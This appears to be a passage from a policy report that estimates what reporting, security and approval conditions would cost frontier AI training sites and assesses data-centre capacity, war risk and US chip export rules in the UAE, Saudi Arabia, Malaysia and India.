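The estimates below are new calculations that apply figures from the Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues to three invented packages of siting conditions. The paper does not include an estimate of what such conditions would cost.

The cheapest package is the reporting duties alone. There seems to be no published price for them, so suppose they occupy ten full-time staff at $300,000 each, which is probably generous. That is $3 million a year, or about $25 million over twelve years at the model's discount rate, and $37 million in total if the value after year twelve falls in proportion. The site loses less than 0.4% of its value, about as much as it would from opening three weeks late.

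A security package is harder to price. Published work describes what the highest level of protection would involve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), for example, describes a purpose-built site with strictly separated computer systems and one-way data links that could protect trained models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. But a dollar figure for protecting a training site is hard to find, so the share that security adds to construction costs has to be assumed.

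Suppose that the site costs $5 billion to build and equip, including $1.5 billion for the building, power and cooling. Security measures that added 10% to that $1.5 billion would cost $150 million, and measures that added 25% would cost $375 million. The Carnegie paper's estimate for land, $61 million or about 1% of capital spending, implies a total closer to $6 billion. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the full yearly cost of a larger American site at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $850 million a year for 100 MW. That is too little to replace the chips in a $6 billion site every four years, so the true total may well be below $5 billion.

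Security could also make the site less productive. In the Carnegie model, a 5% change in revenue changes life cycle value by about 8.5%, so each 1% of revenue is worth about $170 million. If strictly separating systems reduced the site's useful output by 1%, the operator would lose more than it spent on the cheaper set of building works.

Security costs depend heavily on timing. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level of protection, concentrates on requirements that operators must plan years ahead, such as those for construction and hardware purchases. A government that announced such a standard when a site was half built would probably delay the project as well as add to its cost.

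In the third package, the operator needs an approval that delays the opening. The cost of the delay comes directly from the model: $178 million for three months, $353 million for six and $543 million for twelve.

These prices apply only if the approval delays the site. Developers often pursue permits at several sites at once and while other work continues. In New Carlisle, Indiana, construction of the Amazon site went ahead during air-quality permitting, and nearly 500 MW was running within eighteen months. A three-month safety review that ran alongside construction would cost little more than staff time.

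Requiring approval at the end, once the chips are installed, is far more expensive because the owner has already paid for them and they lose value whether or not they run. If a regulator kept a complete 100 MW site idle for a month, the owner would forgo almost $200 million in revenue, more than it would lose from a three-month delay before it had bought the chips. An order to halt a training run could in principle cost as much. But unless the order covered every use of the site, the developer could switch the chips to inference or rent them out, and would lose much less.

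### Which packages would move a site?

The table compares two possible coalition members with outside hosts before any conditions apply. The American rows apply to a coalition that includes the United States, and the British rows to one that does not. The British figures use the rough $1.4 billion estimate above.

| Member | Outside host | Member's position, per 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| United States | UAE, no war effects | $350 million behind |
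| United States | UAE, short war | $170 million ahead |
| United States | UAE, prolonged war | $780 million ahead |
| United States | India, normal taxes | up to $540 million ahead |
| United States | India, tax holiday | roughly level or behind |
| Britain | United States | about $1.4 billion behind |
| Britain | India, normal taxes | about $0.9 to $1.4 billion behind |
| Britain | UAE, no war effects | about $1.8 billion behind |

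Reporting duties would not erase the American lead in any row where the United States is clearly ahead. In the short-war case, a three-month approval step would be just enough to make the UAE the better choice. In the prolonged-war case, the United States would remain slightly ahead even with reporting, the more expensive security works and a six-month approval step, which would together cost $765 million. Against India under normal taxes, a twelve-month approval step would erase the American lead, but a three-month one might not.

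If the war has no effect, the United States has no advantage over the UAE, and a developer that followed the model would choose the UAE even without conditions. Britain likewise has no advantage over any of the three outside hosts. A developer that trains in Britain anyway must have reasons that the model leaves out, such as public contracts that require local hosting or engineers who do not want to move.

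Suppose that one developer values such reasons at $1.5 billion and another at $3 billion. Both choose Britain over Texas, since both amounts exceed the $1.4 billion deficit. Britain then introduces reporting duties, the cheaper security works and a three-month approval step, at a total cost of $365 million. That is more than the first developer's $100 million margin but less than the second's $1.6 billion, so only the first leaves. How much capacity moves abroad depends on how many developers resemble the first one, which cannot be estimated from the model.

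So a large deficit does not imply large leakage. Developers that care only about speed and cost already avoid Britain and Germany, so conditions there would not change where they build. Finland and Canada may have more to lose. They trail the United States by less than $540 million, so they are the members of a narrow coalition most likely to attract developers with no particular tie to the country, and those developers can most easily choose Texas instead.

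The cost of a condition also gives a developer a reason to move only if it would spend less in the other country. A developer that would secure its site to the same standard in Abu Dhabi would save nothing on security by leaving Britain, and might have to spend more. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes reinforced construction, underground halls and air defence as available but costly, and says they are unlikely to reliably stop sustained drone attacks like those that hit Gulf data centres in March 2026.

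However, developers may not spend enough on security in any country unless they are required to. IFP, an American think tank, argues that developers are racing each other and that their weak security is a market failure. If so, a strict standard would add to their costs in member states.

### How far to trust the comparison

The UAE ranks first in the model, but the United States has about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute. That share reflects past decisions about where to build rather than the next one, but it is a reason to look closely at the UAE's lead.

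The Carnegie team have moderate to high confidence in their American timeline and moderate to low confidence in the others. The UAE's 22 months depends heavily on the expected progress of one project, Stargate UAE. For the United States, the team had start dates for 20 large projects. Those that ran mainly on their own power took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The team raised these figures to 18 and 30, partly because queues for power are getting longer. The increase is reasonable, but without it the American average would be 19 months, three months faster than the UAE. The shorter timeline would add nearly $300 million in value at American rates, which would remove most of the UAE's lead.

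GovAI's separate comparison, *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, found that a 100 MW site costs about the same in the UAE as in the United States. The United States has cheaper energy and a more favourable natural environment, but higher construction costs and slower permits. The comparison leaves out differences in grid connection time, the main factor in the Carnegie ranking, and at the time nobody had built a data centre of that size in the UAE. Still, if GovAI are right about costs, any advantage for the UAE must come mostly from speed or from something neither model includes.

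Money may be one reason to choose a site abroad. GovAI suggests that American companies may be interested in the UAE because of subsidies, other business that an investment there might bring, or a wish to hedge against delays at home. Brookings notes that some frontier developers depend on private capital, and that investors in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have used sovereign wealth to buy into AI infrastructure. If a developer needs a Gulf fund's money and the fund wants a local data centre, a reporting duty that costs $37 million in Texas will hardly affect the decision.

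The assumption that revenue is equal everywhere is also fragile. Cloud prices for an older generation of chips were within a 10% band in most of the ten countries in January 2026, and South Korea's were 23% higher. At the model's rate, a 2% difference in revenue would cancel the UAE's lead over the United States. But the cloud prices are for inference, not training, and even for data centres in general, McKinsey, a consultancy, finds that revenue varies less with geography than costs do. Britain does attract investment despite its expensive power, which McKinsey attributes to good fibre connections and nearby users, but those advantages should matter less for training.

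The gap of a few percentage points between the UAE and the United States is therefore too small to rely on. The comparison between types of condition is much more reliable, because reporting would have to cost about ten times as much as assumed here to match the cost of a six-month delay.

**A larger site.** The largest cluster had reached an estimated 1 GW by March 2026, ten times the size of the model's site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the analysis is similar at that size because chips, servers and most construction costs grow roughly in line with capacity. Epoch AI cautions that costs do not scale entirely in proportion, but if they did, a year's delay at a 1 GW site would cost about $5.5 billion. Reporting might need a few more staff, but it would still cost well under 0.1% of the site's value.

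Larger sites also depend more on the grid. On-site gas turbines work well for a few hundred megawatts, but supplying gigawatts with them is difficult. Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain. The British average of 34 months, which gives equal weight to sites with their own turbines, is therefore probably too low for a frontier site. A planned 720 MW data centre in Northumberland is not due to be complete until 2036.

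**Missing countries.** The model does not cover Saudi Arabia, Malaysia or Japan. In a study of data-centre costs in Saudi Arabia, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues think that the country could become a regional centre for AI computing if its present advantages last. They also find that a data centre's costs improve most as it moves from partial to steady use. A training site would get most of that benefit in any country, because its chips are nearly always busy. Neither finding provides a time to power or a life cycle value to compare with the UAE's, so the cost at which a developer would choose Riyadh or Johor over Texas remains unknown.

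### Speed in exchange for conditions

A government can also offset the cost of its conditions by helping the site open sooner. The package that drove the first developer out of Britain cost $365 million. Each month is worth $59 million, so Britain could make up for the package by bringing the opening forward by a little over six months. If the site opened a year earlier, the developer would gain much more than the conditions cost and would have no reason to leave because of them.

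Several governments already offer to connect data centres to power sooner. Britain's AI Growth Zones promise cheaper electricity and faster planning, and aim to cut the wait for a grid connection by up to five years. Saving even six months would nearly offset the cost of the package. France has selected sites near power stations where it expects to connect data centres almost immediately. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments reserve faster treatment for projects that meet set criteria, and note that a government that can shorten the wait has a lot of freedom over what to ask in return. They suggest criteria such as clean energy and payment for grid upgrades. Governments could also add security or reporting requirements. IFP have proposed something similar for the United States, with faster permits and help with energy finance alongside a partnership between government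 and industry to improve AI security.

The promised speed may not arrive, and providing it can be expensive. In 2010 Britain began letting new power plants connect before the grid around them was ready, which cut their average wait by five years. But the grid operator has to compensate plants when it tells them to switch off, which costs bill-payers at least £1 billion a year.

Other countries can also shorten projects, without attaching conditions. If Britain and Texas both cut a year from their projects, Texas would still be cheaper for a developer by the full cost of the British rules. Offering faster projects in exchange for conditions works best when the outside host has little time left to save. That may be nearly true of the UAE, where officials can already direct state-owned utilities to put AI first, but it is clearly not true of India. In the model, cutting a year would lift India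 from fifth place to second.

Giving a data centre a faster grid connection partly means moving it up the queue. If the grid has no spare capacity, this delays other projects, such as a factory or a housing estate. A government could do this for a handful of frontier training sites, but not for every data centre that asked. It would also have to deliver the connection on time, because a developer that accepted the conditions and still waited three years would build its next site somewhere else.

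## How much capacity could the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India add, and how soon?

To avoid a coalition's conditions, a developer would need a site elsewhere with power for tens of thousands of chips. The Gulf states have announced several such sites but opened very few. The property consultancy JLL counts about 1 gigawatt (GW) of data-centre capacity running in the Middle East, 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW in planning, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM, which cites Forbes.

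Only the first gigawatt could run a model today. Most of the capacity under construction should open within about two years, but "planned" capacity can range from a site with a signed power contract to an announcement without a location. If JLL counts both in full, two government-backed programmes make up 11 GW of the planned 12 GW: Abu Dhabi's 5 GW campus and the 6 GW target of Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company.

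Much of the Gulf's existing data centre capacity would be of little use for frontier training. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, cites an industry association's count of around 1 GW installed or under construction in the six Gulf monarchies at the end of 2024, mainly for ordinary cloud computing. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40% of it. He also cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States had about 15 GW for AI alone at the start of 2026 and would have 50 GW by 2028. If that forecast is right, a new 1 GW cluster in the Gulf in 2028 would equal 2% of American AI capacity.

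The countries' electricity systems also differ greatly in size. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025) puts the Gulf monarchies' power generation in 2023 at 756 TWh, though other counts are just over 800. India generated about 1,900 TWh that year and the United States about 4,300. Ten gigawatts of data centres at full load would therefore need 11% or 12% of the Gulf's 2023 output, under 5% of India's and about 2% of America's. The Gulf states would have to build power stations almost as fast as they build data centres. India has more electricity to draw on but would still have to deliver it to the sites.

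### The UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 GW of data centres near Abu Dhabi, originally on a single 26-square-kilometre site. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Everything beyond that phase is still only planned, according to an opinion article in The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

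The first 200 megawatts (MW) of Stargate UAE, in two 100 MW buildings, were close to opening in late 2026. Workers began clearing the land in June 2025. In February 2026 the contractor reported that the structures were up and mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first chips had arrived in the country and the 200 MW would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). A promotional article in June, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), gave the third quarter of the year as the completion date.

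That date seems to have slipped. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), a tracker page updated on 23 November, lists no capacity in operation and projects 200 MW for December. But Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site is a year old, so the December date is an inference, based partly on a comparison with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman that is more than a year late. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were being built faster.

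If the 200 MW opens in December, the project will have taken 18 months from the first land clearing. That would be roughly in line with the Carnegie team's estimate of 22 months from approval, which is based largely on this project.

The remaining 800 MW is much less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. Its optimistic estimate is the third quarter of 2027, which assumes that builders start all eight remaining 100 MW buildings in December 2025 and finish each in a year and a half. The November 2025 image showed no clear sign that work on any of the eight had begun. The image also predates the war with Iran, so January 2028 may be too early.

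The later buildings would add more computing power per megawatt than the earlier ones, because they would hold newer chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. It projects 253,000 for the first 200 MW and just over 2 million for the full gigawatt, so five times the power would supply eight times the computing. Comparing countries only by megawatts therefore understates the computing power of those that build later, as long as they can get the newest chips.

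**Other Emirati sites.** Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the campus, also operates most of the country's existing data centres. Its chief commercial officer said in August that the company had about 300 MW running in the UAE and almost 370 MW more under construction and commissioning (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). The 370 MW probably includes the two Stargate buildings. Khazna's 30 live data centres average only about 10 MW each. Together they have more power than Abilene had in December 2025, but none could host a frontier training run on its own.

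Electricity data roughly support Khazna's self-reported figure. The National cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that data centres in the UAE used about 3 TWh in 2025. That is equivalent to an average load of about 340 MW, including cooling.

Khazna's new sites will be larger. It is designing most of its future data halls for up to 50 MW and says single AI clusters could reach 250 MW. But it also says customers have already leased the capacity under construction, so a developer that left Britain next year would have to wait for a later phase or persuade a tenant to give up space.

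The UAE used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025. Stargate's 1 GW would add 5% to that at full load, and the whole campus it belongs to would add 25%. The National describes two new sources of supply. One is a $6.1 billion project, due in 2027, that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries. The batteries could supply 1 GW for 19 hours, so the operators can promise that output day and night. The other is a 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra, which two state-backed companies are building specifically for data centres.

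Cooling uses part of this supply. A site's power usage effectiveness is its total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. According to Alexander, this ratio averages about 1.8 in the region, compared with 1.54 worldwide, because of the Gulf's heat and shortage of fresh water. A new site with liquid cooling should have a lower ratio. At 1.4, for example, 1 GW of computers would need 1.4 GW of supply, so the two new sources could power about 1.4 GW of computers. That is more than enough for Stargate, but under a third of the planned campus.

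The UAE can probably add the rest faster than most countries, because state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the power lines and much of the demand together. According to Alexander, officials first intended the solar plant to make hydrogen for export, then reassigned most of its output to data centres. The UAE also has no local opposition of the kind that has blocked projects in the United States. Alexander attributes this to subsidised household electricity, which data centres do not make more expensive, and to the rarity of political protest.

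The 200 MW about to open in the UAE matches what Abilene was running in December 2025, so it could support a training run of that generation. The world's largest cluster had already reached a gigawatt by March 2026, almost two years before Epoch AI expects the UAE to reach its full gigawatt.

The partners mostly describe the site as a place to run models for customers. The UAE's ambassador said it could serve roughly half the world's population. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. But Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the site's user, and OpenAI trains frontier models elsewhere. If its contract allows, OpenAI could move a training run to Abu Dhabi and run the displaced inference in another country. This is probably the quickest way for training to shift to the UAE.

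How much capacity other developers can get depends largely on the 4 GW planned after Stargate. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and others, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). No phase beyond the first gigawatt has a public completion date.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's ambitions are similar in size to the UAE's, but it has made less progress towards them. Marks reports in *The Landlord Question* that Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, is aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034. Based on the shares Alexander cites, the whole country had perhaps 400 MW installed or under construction at the end of 2024, and most of that was for conventional cloud services.

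In January 2026 a state infrastructure fund provided a $1.2 billion loan for Humain's first 250 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE cost $7.6 billion, including chips, or $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, 250 MW would cost $9.5 billion. The loan might pay for buildings and power equipment, but Humain or its tenants would have to raise several times as much for the computers.

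Humain's partners have made larger promises. Alexander lists 500 MW with the American developer xAI, 1 GW by 2030 with Cisco and AMD, and up to 1 GW with the national telecoms company. These add up to 2.5 GW, more than Humain's own target for 2030, so some of them must overlap or come later. Most recently, in October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a planned 84 MW project, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*.

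Humain is starting from almost nothing, so it would have to open about 475 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, then about 1 GW a year to reach 6 GW four years later. G42 has needed about 18 months for its first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, even with strong state support and well-known partners. Humain could meet its 2030 target only by building several sites of that size at once. The sovereign wealth fund's backing makes that possible, but there is little sign yet that Humain is doing it.

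Saudi cloud-computing companies pay 4.8 US cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, while American industry pays roughly 9 cents. KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, estimates that this makes a data centre 30% cheaper to build and run over its lifetime. That is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie model, in which a 50% change in the American electricity price alters the value of a 100 MW site by only about $220 million, or 2%. KAPSARC's figure may hold for ordinary data centres, where computers make up a smaller share of the cost. For a site full of AI chips, electricity at half the American price would be worth about as much as opening four months earlier.

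The low price may not last. It reflects the average cost of existing supply, but gigawatts of data centres would need new power stations and power lines, and more desalinated water for cooling. KAPSARC projects that AI data centres could use up to 11.6% of the country's electricity by 2030 if growth is high. Marks argues that the state can easily cover the gap between the tariff and the true cost while data centres use about 1% of national power, but that at 11% someone else, perhaps the operators, may have to pay.

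New solar plants would help contain the cost. Alexander reports that one Saudi project won its contract in October 2025 at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. But that price covers only daytime power, and a training cluster runs day and night, so the operator would also need batteries or gas.

Marks doubts that enough customers exist for the new capacity. American frontier developers have secured most of their training compute through 2027 in long contracts with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so only marginal runs could go elsewhere. He writes that Saudi Arabia's announced training partnerships are thin and that its inference contracts are much larger. He attributes this partly to unsettled law. It is unclear whose law would govern a model that an American developer trained in Riyadh, or whether Saudi Arabia could block an American demand to disclose it.

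Siting conditions across a wide coalition could change that calculation by giving American developers a new reason to consider sites abroad when their contracts run out, but the capacity would have to exist by then. Of the projects Alexander lists, xAI's 500 MW project is the clearest candidate for a frontier cluster, though its purpose and opening date are uncertain.

### War as a limit on the Gulf

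Both Gulf states also face a threat from Iran. Iran's war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit the Bahraini site because of the site's role in providing intelligence to the American military. In April, the Iranian armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

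In September AWS said that it could not restore access to data and resources that customers had held only in one of its UAE zones, which was damaged in the fighting in March. AWS divides each region into zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one.

A cloud company with sites around the world can usually move its customers' work when one site fails. To do the same, a frontier developer would need a spare cluster of similar size. It could protect the model by regularly saving its progress and copying the files abroad, so a missile would destroy days of work rather than months. But it would still lose the chips, and in a race with other developers it might wait a long time for replacements.

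Many commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. An owner who paid that rate each year to insure the first Stargate buildings for their estimated cost of $7.6 billion would spend $380 million annually. Three years of premiums would cost about as much as opening the site a year late.

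Even in the Carnegie model's prolonged-war scenario, premiums are far lower, at 1% of capital spending, or $76 million a year for the same buildings. The higher rate probably reflected panic, and some measures of risk in the region have since settled. Insurers have also reduced how much they will cover, so an owner might be unable to insure the whole site at any price. A state-backed company such as G42 may carry much of the risk itself. A private American developer would find it harder to do the same for its own chips.

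Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers for a data centre cost $5 million to $20 million per site, and advanced security can add up to 5% to construction costs, according to consultants quoted in Forbes and cited by EnterpriseAM. None of these measures would stop a missile. Reuters' sources describe a more ambitious redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus, with drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and some buildings underground. Officials are considering putting the facilities that hold the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains.

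The biggest change is to the layout. Four of Reuters' sources say the 5 GW campus will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, although the first gigawatt will go ahead in one place. This could matter more for training than the cost of concrete. If the UAE splits the other 4 GW into four sites of 1 GW, each could still hold a very large training run. Sixteen sites of 250 MW would have the same total capacity, but each would be only slightly larger than Abilene was in December 2025, and developers will want much more than that by 2030. Every extra site also needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close officials are to a final plan or how it would affect costs and completion dates. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

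Hardening a data centre's buildings does not protect its power supply or its network cables. A training cluster inside a mountain would still stop if a strike cut its power line and the backup supply ran out. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written shortly before the war, warned that Iran or its allies could attack the power stations that supply data centres and the undersea cables that connect them. In 2019 drones hit two Saudi oil-processing plants and disrupted nearly half of the country's oil production.

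Khazna says that all of its data centres kept running throughout the fighting and that the Stargate site had no delivery delays, because it had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and was already storing them on site. Later phases may not have that advantage. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which much of the building material would have to come. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that specialist engineers may be harder to recruit and may ask for hazard pay.

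Before the war, Soliman, who advocates closer American cooperation with the Gulf on AI, estimated that the Gulf states could account for 5% to 10% of the world's new AI processors over the next decade. He later told EnterpriseAM that the war was no reason to stop, and pointed out that Ukraine has kept building computing infrastructure under attack. Ukraine is a weak comparison, because it builds for its own needs and cannot choose another location, as an American developer can. A former commander of the Revolutionary Guard warned in October that Iran might attack AI facilities across the region if the conflict resumed. The war has so far not stopped the projects that were under way when it began, but it may have more effect on commitments that developers have not yet made, and leakage would depend on those.

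### Malaysia

Malaysia is far from the war and already has a large data-centre cluster in Johor. Including unfinished and merely committed sites, the cluster totalled 5.8 GW in mid-2025, more than the whole campus planned in Abu Dhabi. Tenaga Nasional, the utility that supplies peninsular Malaysia, has signed contracts to supply data centres with several gigawatts, but those data centres were drawing less than 1 GW in 2025.

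The difference is partly a matter of timing. An operator signs a supply agreement for the most power it expects ever to need, then fills the building with servers over several years. The utility has to reserve the full amount from the start. If a displaced developer could rent space in one of these partly filled buildings, which already have grid connections, it might install chips within months instead of waiting about two years for a new site. But it would need an operator with at least 200 MW to spare in one place, and Johor's capacity is divided among many companies.

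Peninsular Malaysia's grid could not supply all the announced projects without much more generation. Peak demand there is roughly 20 GW, so 5.8 GW of data centres at full load would equal more than a quarter of it. New gas plants take years to build, and a new tariff schedule in July 2025 raised electricity prices for large users such as data centres.

Water may limit data centre growth in Johor sooner than power does. Many data centres in the tropics cool their equipment by evaporating water, and those in Johor share the state's supply with households, factories and Singapore, which imports water from the state. In November 2025 a Johor official said the state had stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water. Developers can use less by installing closed cooling systems, which reuse water, but these need more electricity in a hot climate.

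The national pause on non-AI data centres could help a frontier developer, because it reserves the remaining water and power for AI projects. It is less clear whether officials would favour a foreign company's training run. A training cluster employs few people and needs no local customers, whereas most operators came to Johor to provide inference and cloud services to Singapore and the rest of the region.

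### India

India has by far the largest power system of the four hosts. A 1 GW cluster at full load would use about 0.5% of the electricity the country generated in 2023, compared with 5% of the UAE's consumption. In October 2025 Google announced one of India's largest AI projects, a $15 billion hub in the eastern port of Visakhapatnam, which it plans to build over five years and which would reach gigawatt scale. Reliance, an Indian energy and telecoms group, is building another of the largest at Jamnagar, on the west coast, which could eventually reach 3 GW, according to press reports in 2025.

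Even at 3 GW, the Jamnagar data centre would need only about 1.4% of India's 2023 electricity generation. Delivering that much electricity to one site would be harder. India has built solar and wind farms faster than the lines to carry their output, and grid operators have had to switch off plants in Rajasthan because the lines were full. Data centres face the same shortage of lines. A new high-voltage route may cross land belonging to thousands of small owners, and disputes over access often delay construction.

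Developers can reduce this risk by choosing a site with its own power supply. Reliance is investing heavily in solar power and batteries in Gujarat and could use them to power part of its Jamnagar campus directly. Google will rely more on the state government of Andhra Pradesh, which has courted its project. State governments and their distribution companies largely handle electricity supply in India, so any central government promise of fast connections depends on the state to carry it out.

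Colt, a data-centre company, took six years after buying land in Mumbai to start running a 100 MW site there, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. OpenAI switched on the first 147 MW at Abilene in 13 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Carnegie team usually count from approvals, which can come long after a land purchase, and because Mumbai is a crowded city. Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar have more space and stronger political support. Still, a developer starting from nothing in India in 2027 could not safely count on having a frontier site before 2030.

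The Indian government's AI computing programme is small. It had about 38,000 processors at the end of 2025, according to Soliman, while Abilene had about 200,000. India's processors would need roughly 40 to 60 MW, depending on the type of chip. The programme also exists to give local start-ups and researchers affordable access, so the government would be unlikely to hand it over to a foreign developer for months of training.

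The two big campuses are more suitable in size, but both already have planned uses. Google will own much of the computing at Visakhapatnam and could use it for training, but other developers would have to compete with Google's services for space there. Reliance wants to sell AI services to India's huge market, though it might well rent part of Jamnagar to a foreign developer that offered a long contract. India's planned tax holiday would favour such exports of computing.

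### The four hosts side by side

The figures below come from different dates and count different things, so they cannot be added up across countries.

| Host | Running | Under construction | Announced | Main limits | Room for a frontier training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About 300 MW at Khazna, mostly in small sites (August 2026) | About 370 MW at Khazna, probably including Stargate's first 200 MW | 1 GW at Stargate, projected for January 2028; 5 GW in all, with no date | War risk; new generation beyond the first 1 to 1.5 GW | 200 MW projected for December 2026 and 1 GW for 2028, with OpenAI as the user |
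| Saudi Arabia | Up to 400 MW, including some still under construction (end of 2024) | Unclear; Humain has partial finance for its first 250 MW | 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034 | Money for chips; new power and water; war risk; customers | None known to be running; xAI's planned 500 MW is the likeliest |
| Malaysia | Less than 1 GW in use (2025) | Part of Johor's 5.8 GW | The rest of Johor's 5.8 GW | Grid capacity and water | Possible in a half-empty site, but capacity is split among many operators |
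| India | About 40 to 60 MW in the public AI programme (2025), plus commercial sites | Early work at Jamnagar | About 1 GW at Visakhapatnam; up to 3 GW at Jamnagar | Transmission lines and land | Possible at either campus around 2030, in competition with the owners' own services |

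## Would outside hosts get the chips, and would US firms be free to build there?

A developer that finds enough power in Abu Dhabi or Johor still needs chips, and nearly all chips suitable for frontier training fall under American export law. The US government can therefore influence leakage even when neither the developer nor the host state is American. In 2026 it made large shipments to the UAE and Qatar much easier and began to require licences for shipments to Malaysia, though the requirement mostly does not apply to American companies. In November, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad.

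### How American law follows a chip abroad

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. US export regulations apply to a chip shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in Abu Dhabi even if it never enters the United States, because *foreign direct product rules* extend the regulations to goods made abroad. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that these rules can apply to a product with no American parts if it was made directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made that way. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools and design software, so the rules also cover the chips of Nvidia's main competitors.

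The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, kept the worldwide rule for advanced chips when it revised its controls in November 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), a chip remains subject to US export controls after a foreign company builds it into a server. The regulations also apply when someone ships the chip to another country or transfers it to a new owner in the same country.

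A chip can fall under these regulations without needing a licence. For AI chips, the rules depend mainly on whether BIS places a country in group A:5, which consists mainly of close allies, or in D:1, D:4 or D:5, which raise security concerns. D:5 contains China and other countries under an American arms embargo. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS now presumes that it will deny most licences for D:5 countries and approve those for D:1 and D:4 countries. Companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they are.

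### What the hosts can buy

The table shows the position in December 2026. The power figures assume 2 kilowatts per chip, as earlier, and would be about half as high if the official counts refer to single processors rather than two-processor modules.

| Host | Who can receive advanced chips without a licence | Everyone else | Published quantity | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Government agencies, eight US companies, and G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 | Licence, with a presumption of approval | 500,000 a year in the reported 2025 plan | 1,000 MW a year |
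| Saudi Arabia | No general exemption | Licence, with a presumption of approval | 35,000 for Humain | 70 MW |
| Qatar | No general exemption | Licence, with a presumption of approval | 300,000 | 600 MW |
| India | Most companies without a parent in China or another embargoed country | Licence, usually refused | No limit | No limit |
| Malaysia | US-headquartered companies, if the exporter reports monthly | Licence, case by case | None | None |

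In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Press reports at the time said the plan would send up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE each year, one-fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. That would fill 1 GW of data centres a year, including about 200 MW for G42.

The first approval for G42 was much smaller. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced in November 2025 that G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That many chips would need about 70 MW, roughly a third of the capacity about to open at Stargate UAE. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, BIS had already cleared two American companies, Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in the UAE, and Microsoft's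 president said his company had to meet "very strict conditions".

BIS went much further in July 2026 with a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), that moved the UAE into Country Group A:5. BIS kept a licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries. The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule sets no annual limit on their purchases. Semafor reported that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, had this status.

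The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and all the end users are on the list. OpenAI and G42 are both on it, so chip rules do not prevent OpenAI from training a model at Stargate UAE. Anthropic is not on the list, although Amazon is. Anthropic could request approval, and the Commerce Secretary would have to decide within 30 days. It could perhaps instead rent computing from Amazon in the UAE, but only if BIS did not count a cloud customer as an end user of the chips.

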